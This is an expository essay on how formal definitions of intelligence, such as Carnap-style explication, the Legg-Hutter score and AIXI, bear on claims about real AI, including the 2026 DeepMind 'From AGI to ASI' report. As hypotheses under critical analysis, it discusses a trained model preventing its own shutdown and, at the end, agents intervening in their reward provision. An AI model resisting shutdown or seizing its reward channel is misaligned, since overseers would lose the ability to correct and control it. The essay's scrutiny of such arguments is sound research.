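# When formal definitions of intelligence, agency and optimization license conclusions about real AI

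## What a formal definition is for, and how it can be tested

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. In the mathematical part of its theory, a researcher exactly defines a word such as "intelligence", "agent" or "optimizer", proves a theorem about everything that fits the definition, and then draws a conclusion about the AI systems that companies build or may soon build. Philosophers call the first step, replacing an everyday term with an exact one, explication. They have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, and their work helps in judging when the conclusion follows.

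A short argument of this kind runs:

1. An intelligent agent is, by definition, one that collects as much reward as possible across a wide range of environments.
2. An agent that collects as much reward as possible will prevent its own shutdown whenever shutdown would cost it reward and prevention is cheap.
3. Companies are training more and more intelligent models.
4. Sooner or later, therefore, a trained model will prevent its own shutdown.

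An *environment* is whatever an agent acts on and receives observations from, such as a game, a file system or a conversation. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history of observations. *Reward* is a number that a learner receives during training or interaction as feedback on what it did. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Reward is different from utility, because a learner can receive plenty of reward without preferring it to other things. A *trained model* is a neural network after an optimization procedure has used data or rewards to set its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The trained models that ChatGPT runs on supply policies, because they give probabilities for what comes next based on the conversation so far.

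The claim that a reward-maximizing agent prevents its shutdown is close to a tautology, since an agent that passed up an easy way to keep more reward would not be maximizing reward. But "intelligent" means something different in the definition than in the remark about companies. People who call a new model more intelligent usually mean that it writes better programs or proves harder theorems. They have not shown that no other policy could collect more reward across a wide range of environments. So the argument also needs the premise that models intelligent in the everyday sense fit the definition closely enough for the claim about shutdown to apply. That premise may be true, but it is an empirical claim about neural networks and needs evidence.

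### Carnap's account of explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard account of explication in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He used the term for replacing a vague concept, the *explicandum*, with a more exact one, the *explicatum*, that serves a stated purpose better.

Carnap wanted the explicandum, the concept to be defined, clarified informally before anyone defined it, with examples of the uses one means to include and exclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap notes that when the logician Alfred Tarski defined truth in the 1930s, he meant "true" as in "true sentence", not as in "true friend". This preliminary step clarified much of the dispute over probability, where Carnap's contemporaries had been attacking one another's definitions. As Chen (2026) recounts in *On the universal definition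 of intelligence*, Carnap looked at what each of them was trying to define. He found that some were defining the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and others the relative frequency of an event in the long run, so a definition of one did not compete with a definition of the other.

Carnap's treatment of confirmation is even closer to the problem with the shutdown argument. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H *absolutely* if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some fixed threshold. It confirms H *incrementally* if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H before the evidence. A positive test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.1 percent to 5 percent confirms the disease incrementally but, on any sensible threshold, not absolutely. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that a few apparent truisms about confirmation together imply that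 every statement confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this absurd result arises because some of the truisms concern absolute confirmation and others incremental confirmation. Carnap himself confused the two in parts of the first edition, as he admitted in the preface to the second, so writers on AI could make the same kind of mistake even when they have written out their definitions.

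Once the explicandum is clear, Carnap listed four requirements for choosing the explicatum. Similarity means that the new concept can be used in most of the cases where people have used the old one, though Carnap allowed "considerable differences". Exactness means that explicit rules govern the concept's use and connect it to a system of other scientific concepts. Fruitfulness means that the concept helps to state general truths, which are laws if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical. Simplicity matters only where the other three requirements leave a choice.

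Carnap's example of fish shows why a new definition can give up some similarity to the old concept. In the older usage he had in mind, a fish was roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists found that such animals have few other properties in common. Carnap's term Piscis covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life, which excludes whales. These animals share many more properties, so the concept supports more general statements. *Carnap on concept determination* (Justus 2011) calls the example dated because biologists now exclude whales on grounds of ancestry, but the reasoning still holds. Similarly, in 2006 the International Astronomical Union required a planet to orbit the Sun, to be nearly round under its own gravity and to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto and kept the other eight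 familiar planets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* article treats it as a simple and largely unproblematic explication.

Whales were fish in the old sense of the word, and nobody discovered otherwise. Carnap wrote of an explication that "the question whether the solution is right or wrong makes no good sense", and that one should ask whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another. The answer depends on the purpose, and two explicata of one concept can each be better for a different purpose.

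Justus gives an example from ecology, where biologists had long spoken loosely of a balance of nature and in the twentieth century produced two exact versions of it. An ecosystem at equilibrium is *Lyapunov stable* if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it at all later times. The ecologist David Tilman's *temporal stability* is the average total biomass of a community divided by the standard deviation of that total. Lyapunov stability has a large body of mathematics behind it, but it is hard to check in a meadow, because "all later times" requires endless observation and a second disturbance usually arrives before the effects of the first have played out. Temporal stability requires only repeated weighing, but it lacks a comparable theory and leaves out how the community responds to a disturbance, which many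 would regard as central to the idea. Definitions in AI theory often resemble Lyapunov stability in that they support strong theorems but have conditions that are very hard to check in a real system.

### Whether explication changes the subject

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to the whole method in 1963. He argued that someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand that concept, so offering an exact scientific substitute is "to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart.

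Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes but crude for many of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices of tissue uses a microtome, a machine built for that, and nobody complains that this evades the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Carnap thought that many philosophical puzzles come from the crudeness of ordinary language, and that a better tool removes them.

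Maher (2007) argues in *Explication Defended* that explication is sound but that Carnap's defence of it is inadequate. He objects that Strawson's inquirer has a question about the ordinary concept, whereas Carnap's bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, so Carnap's reply does not help the inquirer. Maher then explains how a result about the new concept can bear on the old one. Given an ordinary sentence S whose truth is in doubt, one replaces its vague concepts with exact ones to get a sentence S′, and settles S′ by proof. This does not settle S, but it helps in three ways. Writing S′ often reveals that S was ambiguous or incomplete. If the exact concepts have matched the ordinary ones well in other cases, that is some reason to expect a match here. And one can translate the proof back into ordinary terms, step by step, and see whether it still persuades.

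Maher tried this on a claim by the philosopher Jean Nicod that a law of the form "All F are G" becomes more probable when someone finds a thing that is both F and G. Trying to state the claim exactly showed that Nicod had not specified what else the observer already knows. Maher assumed no background evidence, proved the exact version of the claim false, and found that the proof still made sense when restated in everyday words.

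Two of Carnap's criteria, similarity and fruitfulness, are in a related tension. The new concept should match the old one, but it should also bring out something the old one did not, which is hard to do without departing from it. An exact copy of the everyday concept of fish would have taught zoologists nothing. How much departure is tolerable depends on how the result is used. Zoologists can keep stating their results in terms of Piscis, but alignment arguments tend to return to the old vocabulary at the end, with a warning about what intelligent machines will do. Strawson's objection has real force there unless someone has translated the result back in the way Maher describes.

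### Carnap's criteria applied to artificial intelligence

Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses Carnap's four requirements to compare definitions of AI. To meet Wang's similarity requirement, a definition must cover an average human being, not depend on features only humans have, and exclude a program that sorts lists. Exactness rules out defining intelligence through equally vague words such as "mind" or "thinking". Wang considers a definition fruitful if it helps engineers decide what to build.

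Wang describes any system by the sequence of its inputs, internal states and outputs, and sorts definitions of intelligence by which of these must resemble the human case. Some definitions require a structure like the brain's. Others require humanlike behaviour. People commonly read Alan Turing's imitation game as a definition of this second kind, although Turing offered it only as a sufficient sign of thinking. Other definitions are based on the problems a system can solve, or on mental functions such as planning and learning. The last group is based on a general principle that links the whole of a system's experience to what it does. Wang's own definition, which belongs to this group, is that intelligence is the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. "Insufficient" here means that the system has finite processing power, that new tasks can arrive at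 any moment and with time limits, and that nothing restricts what those tasks may be about.

The opening line of the shutdown argument is modeled on Legg and Hutter's definition, which is also the basis of a numerical score. Wang admires the definition's exactness and simplicity but doubts its similarity and fruitfulness. Wang's own definition, which treats "having a constant and invariant ability" as the opposite of intelligence, doesn't settle whether a language model with fixed parameters is intelligent. Such a system does not change as it works, but it can pick up a new task from a few examples in the conversation. A reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), proposed giving somewhat more weight to success at tasks, partly to fit how people apply the word "intelligence" to animals and human experts.

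The choice among these definitions can decide a question about safety before anyone has examined a machine. Wang observes that if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines more intelligent than humans are possible and perhaps inevitable, because the machines' set keeps growing while the human set stays roughly the same. Wang instead defines intelligence as a set of principles that people must understand in order to build it into a machine, and so sees no room for a superintelligence beyond human comprehension. This inference is weak, because people can understand the rules by which a chess program searches and still be unable to foresee its moves or beat it. People worry about losing to such machines, and they would have the same reason to worry if Wang's definition kept the machines from being called superintelligent.

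Carnap's requirements also do not determine which definition is best. Chen applied the same four requirements to six definitions of intelligence and chose the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Wang concedes that researchers weight the requirements differently and subjectively. This matters less than it might seem for an argument about AI, because the argument determines what the definition is for.

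### Three questions for an argument about trained models

An argument that goes from a formal definition to a trained model has to answer three questions.

- What does the definition keep of the ordinary concept, and what does it drop?
- Does the trained model meet the theorem's conditions, and how could anyone check?
- Does the conclusion, restated about that model, still support the argument?

A definition can safely leave out part of a concept if the argument never uses that part. For example, defining intelligence as success at collecting reward leaves out understanding and consciousness. This doesn't weaken an argument that a machine could take resources from people, since that argument depends only on what the machine can bring about. But an argument that such a machine would grasp what its makers meant needs a definition that includes understanding.

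A theorem applies to a system only if the system meets the theorem's conditions. Some conditions concern behaviour, and an experimenter can test them by putting the model in various situations. Others concern what happens inside the network, and testing them requires methods that examine its internals. If a condition covers every possible environment, or all later times (as in Lyapunov stability), no finite set of tests can establish it, though a single failure can refute it. Support for such a condition has to come from knowledge of how the model works or how its developers trained it.

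Trained models rarely meet such conditions exactly. The usual reply is that they come close, but whether that is enough depends on the theorem. In 1940 the mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked when "changing a little the hypotheses of a theorem" leaves its conclusion true, or approximately true. According to Rassias, in *On the Ulam Problem for Euler Quadratic Mappings*, D. H. Hyers solved the problem a year later for linear mappings, where coming close is enough. If f(x + y) never differs from f(x) + f(y) by more than ε, then some function A satisfies A(x + y) = A(x) + A(y) exactly and stays within ε of f everywhere. The proof begins by setting y = x, which puts f(2x)/2 within ε/2 of f(x). Doubling again adds an error of at most ε/4, then ε/8, and so on, and the errors sum to no more than ε.

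Other theorems fail when an exact relation is replaced by an approximate one. "Exactly as long as" sorts rods into groups, with each rod in only one group. The proof relies on the fact that if a is as long as b, and b is as long as c, then a is as long as c. This no longer holds if the relation is loosened to "within a millimetre of the length of". In a row of a thousand rods, each 0.9 millimetres longer than the one before, every neighbouring pair satisfies the looser relation, but the first and last rods differ by almost 90 centimetres, so the relation no longer sorts the rods into separate groups. Carnap met this difficulty in the 1920s when he tried to construct qualities such as colours from similarities between experiences, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, small differences can add up.

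The shutdown argument has the same weakness. Suppose a model meets one situation at a time, at random, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each. A policy with the highest possible expected reward (the average over situations, weighted by their probability) must choose a best action in every situation that has some chance of occurring. If one situation in ten thousand offers a chance to prevent shutdown, and prevention earns more reward there, that policy prevents it. A policy whose expected reward is within 0.001 of the maximum, which would be a superb result for any training procedure, may prevent shutdown or permit it, because even the worst action in that situation lowers expected reward by at most 0.0001. A weaker result holds for this second policy: it can fall short by half a point or more in at most one situation in 500, because more frequent failures would push the average loss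 above 0.001. This result needs its own proof, and it holds only while situations keep arriving with the same probabilities. A model in use may meet quite different situations from those in its training.

The conclusion, restated for such a model, is that it will usually choose well-rewarded actions in situations like those it trained on. That may be enough for an argument that AI systems will be useful. A warning about rare, high-stakes moments needs other evidence, such as experiments that put models into those moments and record what they do. The warning could still be correct. When a trained model doesn't meet a theorem's conditions, neither the theorem nor the failure to meet them is evidence about whether the model is safe.

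## A universal score of intelligence

The opening premise of the shutdown argument comes from a definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed what psychologists and AI researchers had said about intelligence into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula that gives every policy a number between 0 and 1, its *Legg-Hutter score*. Both now work at Google DeepMind, and in 2026 they and several colleagues used the score to discuss how far machine intelligence could exceed the human level.

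### Building the formula

An environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The environment is defined as a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, a player who keeps count will notice and switch. Legg and Hutter express goals through reward, as an animal trainer does with treats, because they did not want to assume that the agent understands language.

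The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there. Since the interaction may go on forever, this total could be infinite. The usual remedy is to give later rewards less weight, but how quickly the weights shrink then determines how far ahead an agent should plan, and for any planning horizon, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1. Within that limit, they include every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. There are infinitely many of these, ranging from the coin game to detailed simulations of physics.

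If infinitely many environments all had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, and they justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the accepted answer for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58. Test-takers who expect simple patterns get the mark, and Legg and Hutter wanted their score to reward the same habit.

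They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a typical random string of that length has no program much shorter than itself. The program has to run on some particular universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can imitate any other, and this one is the *reference machine*. If K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ, its weight is 2^−K(μ), so that each additional bit halves the weight. The score of a policy π is its value in each environment, multiplied by the weight of that environment and added up:

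Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

No program can compute K in general, so the score defines intelligence but can't yet be used to test for it. Legg and Hutter could still work out how some simple agents compare. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low, because it collects reward in one rather complex environment and fails in nearly all others. A crude program that only records which action has worked best after each observation would score higher. This fits the common complaint that chess computers are too narrow to be intelligent. The score doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent, so an enormous table of stored answers could score well too.

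AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is also uncomputable.

The score relies heavily on Occam's razor to justify its weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses tying intelligence to the quality of decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. A reader who agrees can still accept the values V(π, μ) but no longer has the reason given for combining them with these weights.

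### Changing the reference machine

Suppose there were only two environments, A and B. Policy p earns 1 in A and 0.2 in B, and policy q earns 0.3 in A and 0.9 in B. If the shortest program for A is 2 bits long and the shortest for B is 5, the weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Policy p then scores 0.256 and q scores 0.103. On a different reference machine, A might need 5 bits and B 2. The weights then swap, so p scores 0.081 and q scores 0.234. Since p leads by 0.7 in A and trails by 0.7 in B, the ranking depends entirely on which environment has the shorter program.

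People who use Kolmogorov complexity for other purposes rarely worry about which universal machine they use, because of the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed program called a compiler, so switching machines changes a complexity by at most the length of the compiler. A difference of a few hundred bits is negligible for a file with a complexity of a million bits. But in the Legg-Hutter score complexity is an exponent, so c additional bits change a weight by a factor of 2^c. Three bits made a factor of eight in the toy example, which was enough to reverse the ranking, and a hundred bits would make a factor of about 10^30.

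Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be large.

### Machines on which AIXI fails

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any computable policy, however foolish, and construct a reference machine on which AIXI will imitate it.

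1. Take the ordinary mixture of all computable environments, weighted by simplicity on some ordinary machine. Define a new environment that behaves exactly like this mixture as long as the agent does what the foolish policy would do. After the first departure from that policy, the new environment pays a reward of 0 forever.
2. Choose a reference machine on which this punishing environment has a very short program. It then receives almost all of the weight, and the ordinary mixture receives a small share, ε/(1 + ε). Every computable environment keeps some weight, so the machine is still universal.
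3. While the agent follows the foolish policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations with the same probabilities. Nothing the agent sees can therefore make the threat of punishment less credible to it.
4. Departing from the policy earns 0 if the threat is real and at most 1 if it is not, so its expected reward is less than ε. AIXI sticks to the foolish policy whenever that policy promises more than ε.

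With ε at 0.001, AIXI will accept an expected reward of 0.002 even if a far better option is one action away. Leike and Hutter call this assignment of weights the *dogmatic prior*. In their example, an agent earns a point for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If the foolish policy gets only every third bit right, so does AIXI, which is worse than random guessing would do on average.

The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of machine. If a foolish policy scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior copies that policy until the remaining rewards count for little, so it also scores close to the minimum on the ordinary machine. An unchanged AIXI can also score badly if the measure changes. If the measure gives nearly all its weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first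 action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI scores at most ε, while policies that begin differently score at least 1 − ε. Finally, every computable policy, even one that does nothing, comes within ε of the maximum on some machine. On a machine with a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI has the highest possible score and behaves almost exactly like the policy, so the policy scores almost as high.

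A rule that admits only machines with short compilers to and from some standard machine would have to be very strict to exclude the dogmatic ones, and someone would still have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter give the lengths of these compilers. To imitate the ordinary machine, the dogmatic one needs at most log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is 10 bits when ε is 0.001. In the other direction, the ordinary machine needs enough bits to describe itself, the number ε and the foolish policy, plus a constant. The foolish policy can be to do nothing, which takes very few bits to describe. The rule works better against another of their constructions, in which the machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits so that nothing the agent does makes any difference, because the compiler for that machine grows by a bit for every step of the agent's lifetime.

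The physicist Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine without assuming a standard in advance. As Leike and Hutter describe it, he let universal machines imitate one another, with an imitation being more probable if it needed a shorter compiler. He then looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists.

These theorems show that universality alone does not exclude absurd rankings, so a claim that one agent scores higher than another is incomplete unless it specifies the reference machine. They do not show that a machine someone would actually pick gives absurd rankings. The formula looks exact, but it does not meet Carnap's requirement of exactness without a reference machine, because it does not yet determine an order.

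### Two attempts to make the score practical

Legg had meanwhile tried choosing a simple machine and looking at the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) avoided computing Kolmogorov complexity by sampling programs. Choosing each bit of a program by coin toss produces a particular program of length l with probability 2^−l. Short programs therefore come up more often, and a plain average of an agent's rewards over many sampled programs gives each program roughly the right weight.

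Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that writes a random symbol. Each sampled program acted as an environment, reading the agent's actions and writing rewards between −100 and 100. They discarded programs that computed for too long. The first bit of each program determined whether the sign of the rewards was reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

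Legg and Veness tested a random agent, an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. They used 10,000 sampled programs for each test, except with MC-AIXI, which was much slower to run. When each trial lasted 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more time to search raised its score. The order also stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the positions of reward and observation in the output.

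This is some evidence that a plain machine gives unsurprising results, but it is limited. All the variants were small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness call their result "one data point". They point out that a machine resembling the language Lisp would favour environments with compact descriptions in terms of lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. They also judged success by agreement with their own prior ranking. In Carnap's terms, they tested similarity to the old concept on a few easy cases, where people already agreed about which agent was cleverer.

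The test in *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) uses language models as the reference machines. Models have to continue sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. A sequence's difficulty depends on the lowest-scoring hint that leads a small reference model to the right continuation. A hint's score is the sum of its length in bits, which is shorter the more probable its wording is under the reference model, and the logarithm of the number of tokens the model generates. What counts as simple therefore depends on human culture, and "the kings and queens of England" is a short program. Twelve language models attempted 51 sequences certified with the reference model Qwen3-14B. Their success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' estimated abilities also correlated at 0.76 with an index that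 the research group Epoch AI compiles from other benchmarks.

Hernández-Orallo repeated the exercise with other reference models. For six of the twelve models, the table gives the difficulty in bits at which the fitted success rate drops to two thirds.

| Model tested | Reference model Qwen3-14B | Reference model Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 129 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 | 128 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 116 | 130 |
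| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 122 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59 | 71 |

The four strong models stay well ahead of the two weaker ones whichever reference model sets the difficulties, but the order within each group changes. GPT-5.6-sol drops from first place to third, though by only a few bits, and the two weaker models trade places by a wider margin. Part of the change comes from the questions, because Phi-4 certified only 38 sequences and some of them were different. Still, as one would hope with reasonable reference machines, only the large differences survive a change of machine. The test covers much less than the Legg-Hutter score does, because a model that continues a sequence never has to act, explore or deal with the consequences of its choices. Hernández-Orallo also notes that the sequences lean heavily towards English and Western culture.

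### The weight of simple environments

Even with an agreed machine, the score depends mostly on performance on small, abstract puzzles. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The threshold varies with the machine, but there always is one, because the weights add up to at most 1 and so all the environments beyond some level of complexity can together barely change the score. In Legg and Veness's experiment, almost 40 percent of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer.

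Failing completely in one environment that takes a thousand bits to describe lowers a policy's score by at most 2^−1000, which is less than 10^−301. A thousand bits is about two lines of text, and a faithful description of a hospital or a software company would surely take far more. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a near-maximal score about what a policy does in any single complicated situation. The shutdown argument concerns such a situation, so the score supports it even less than the 0.001 shortfall example in the previous section suggested.

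The formula doesn't guarantee that a system skilled in simple environments will also be skilled in complicated ones. One could defend the score by saying that the two tend to go together, since both draw on an ability to learn, and that may be true of many systems. But Deep Blue was superb at chess and helpless at simple things, and the crude program with its table of payoffs does well only in simple environments.

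### From the score to superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, use the score to frame the future of AI. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks people care about. They place both on a continuum of Legg-Hutter intelligence that ends in AIXI, and argue that this continuum makes sharp definitions of AGI and ASI unnecessary. They say that their use of the score is "not literal" and is meant to give the discussion a formal grounding. How much grounding it gives depends on which conclusion one wants to draw.

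Once someone has chosen a reference machine, a scale exists by construction. It is less clear that the scale is a continuum. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the first action determines the total reward. On this machine, no deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999. A policy that tosses a coin to choose its first action would score in that gap, but nobody would call it moderately intelligent.

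The bigger difficulty is that the report defines AGI and ASI by tasks of human interest, which are complicated and so have almost no weight in the formula. A system could improve from AGI to ASI with hardly any change in its score. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the score to tasks of current and future human interest, but acknowledge that a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A more relevant score may therefore lose much of the theory that made the original attractive.

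The score also has an upper limit, because rewards in the formula are bounded. AIXI by definition reaches the highest score. This limit applies to average reward across all computable environments, so we can't infer from it how much any machine could achieve in this world. Genewein and colleagues list other limits on real machines, such as the speed of light, the energy that computation requires and the time that physical experiments take.

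Nobody knows how far below the limit people are, either. Legg and Hutter wondered in 2007 whether humans might score no better than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialized for human senses. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes, but their result doesn't provide a method for finding such policies. They prove it by storing AIXI's actions for a finite number of initial steps in a table, and no general procedure can compute the table's entries. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI is unlikely to stall near the human level, because computers are fast and programs are easy to copy. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't depend on the score.

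Ranking today's models on the scale is harder. A trained model supplies a policy, so the formula assigns it a number once someone has specified how it receives observations and rewards and how it outputs actions. Comparing the model with AIXI raises a further problem, because AIXI starts with no data and learns everything during the interaction, whereas a language model has already trained on much of the internet. The model could immediately answer a question about French history that AIXI could not answer in its first moments, but that would not make the model the better learner. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that AIXI should be compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm together, or else that AIXI should first receive the same data as the model. This correction is sound, but it complicates popular versions of the argument, which place AGI, ASI and AIXI on a single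 line. The line then ranks learning algorithms, and a particular chatbot has no defined position on it until someone specifies which data AIXI receives first.

A ranking of trained models against one another can avoid this problem, but no existing test provides one for the full score. Legg and Veness tested small learning programs, and Hernández-Orallo's sequence tests don't involve action. Genewein and colleagues warn that the abilities of real systems may be jagged, far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. They also consider designing a practical test of general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem.

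The most ambitious conclusion is that current training methods lead towards the limit. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and their training minimizes *log loss*, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what comes next. A model with a low log loss can compress the text into few bits. In theory, the ideal compressor is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. AIXI uses it to form its beliefs. Genewein and colleagues therefore regard training on internet text as an approximation of universal compression with limited resources. By analogy with AIXI, adding planning and decision-making would give a general agent. They say this lends some support to the conjecture that current methods can go quite far, but that the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

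One gap between this argument and the endpoint is that minimizing log loss on a body of text teaches a model the probabilities in that text. The model would learn the universal mixture only if the text came from that mixture, and internet text does not. In effect, the training data replace the reference machine in determining which patterns the model treats as likely. Genewein and colleagues come close to saying this when they suggest that collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources may solve the problem of choosing a machine.

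The other gap lies between predicting and acting. If one changes the reference machine, the bound on the number of errors that Solomonoff induction makes changes only by a constant, so a good predictor is good on any machine in the long run. Leike and Hutter proved that no such guarantee holds for AIXI. An agent with a dogmatic prior learns to predict the consequences of what it does, and still never discovers that another action would have paid more. So even a proof that training approaches perfect prediction would leave open whether the resulting agent approaches AIXI's score. That depends on what the agent tries out, and the theory of prediction does not cover it. (AIXI has further oddities, including its attitude to its own reward and the fact that its model of the world has no place for itself, which the next section takes up.)

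### Whether there is a single scale

A universal score assumes that success in different environments can meaningfully be added up. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) call this assumption part of *intelligence realism*, the view that intelligence is one capacity that all systems have to some degree. They contrast it with *intelligence pluralism*, the view that there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of body and surroundings, with no common measure. In their reading, the weights make Legg and Hutter's formula realist, because a weighted sum treats environments as comparable on a single scale.

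Pluralists use desert ants as an example. An ant crossing featureless ground keeps track of the distance and direction it has walked and calculates a straight line home. This method would do badly in a forest full of obstacles, where steering by landmarks would work well. A realist can answer that both methods approximate the solution to the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that the analyst invented this problem, since nothing in the ant's life corresponds to it.

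Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, which supports the pluralist. Wherever two policies first choose differently, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after one choice and 0 forever after the other. The whole ranking of policies therefore comes from the weights placed on environments. Alexander reaches a similar position by treating environments as voters, each of which votes for the agent that gets more reward in it. Different electorates can elect different agents, and Alexander suggests that they may measure different types of intelligence.

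Pluralism also has a drawback, as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. A realist may also point to Hernández-Orallo's correlation with Epoch AI's index as a sign that abilities do go together in current language models. Pluralists could answer that these models have similar designs and learn from similar text, so a correlation among them is little evidence about ants, octopuses or a future system with a different design.

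If an explication only has to serve its purpose, as Carnap held, a weighted sum can be a good one even if no capacity in nature corresponds to it, much as a price index is useful although it isn't the price of any one thing. But the weights have to suit that purpose. If the purpose is to warn that machines could take control from people, the weights should favor environments where the two would compete, such as markets, laboratories, computer networks and politics. A pluralist can accept evidence that a machine is superior in each of these and be as worried as any realist, but will not infer superiority in all of them from a high general score. That inference requires data on how abilities correlate in the systems that companies train.

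## The ideal reward maximizer and the claim that trained models seek reward

AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score because Hutter designed it to collect as much reward as possible in any computable environment. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would take control of the process that delivers its reward, and that people could not safely interfere. Applying this argument to trained models requires the further assumption that training a network with reward makes it seek reward. Researchers have disputed that assumption for years, and in 2026 some of them began to measure how far it holds.

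### How AIXI chooses an action

At every step, AIXI uses the computable environments that fit its history to calculate the probability of each possible next observation and reward after each action it could take. It repeats this for each later step up to its planning horizon. It then calculates each action's expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

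This method makes AIXI experiment when it expects to gain reward by doing so, even though it has no built-in preference for exploring. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. If AIXI has only one pull left, the levers are equally good. If it has ten, the familiar lever gives a total of 5. Trying the unknown lever first gives a total of 10 if it is the good one and 4.5 if AIXI has to switch back after one pull, for an average of 7.25, so AIXI tries the unknown lever.

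AIXI receives reward along with its observations, and its only goal is to maximize that reward. It therefore has to learn what raises or lowers the reward, just as it learns everything else about its environment.

### The argument for intervening in reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made this the starting point of *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going, and they assume the box is always right. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward.

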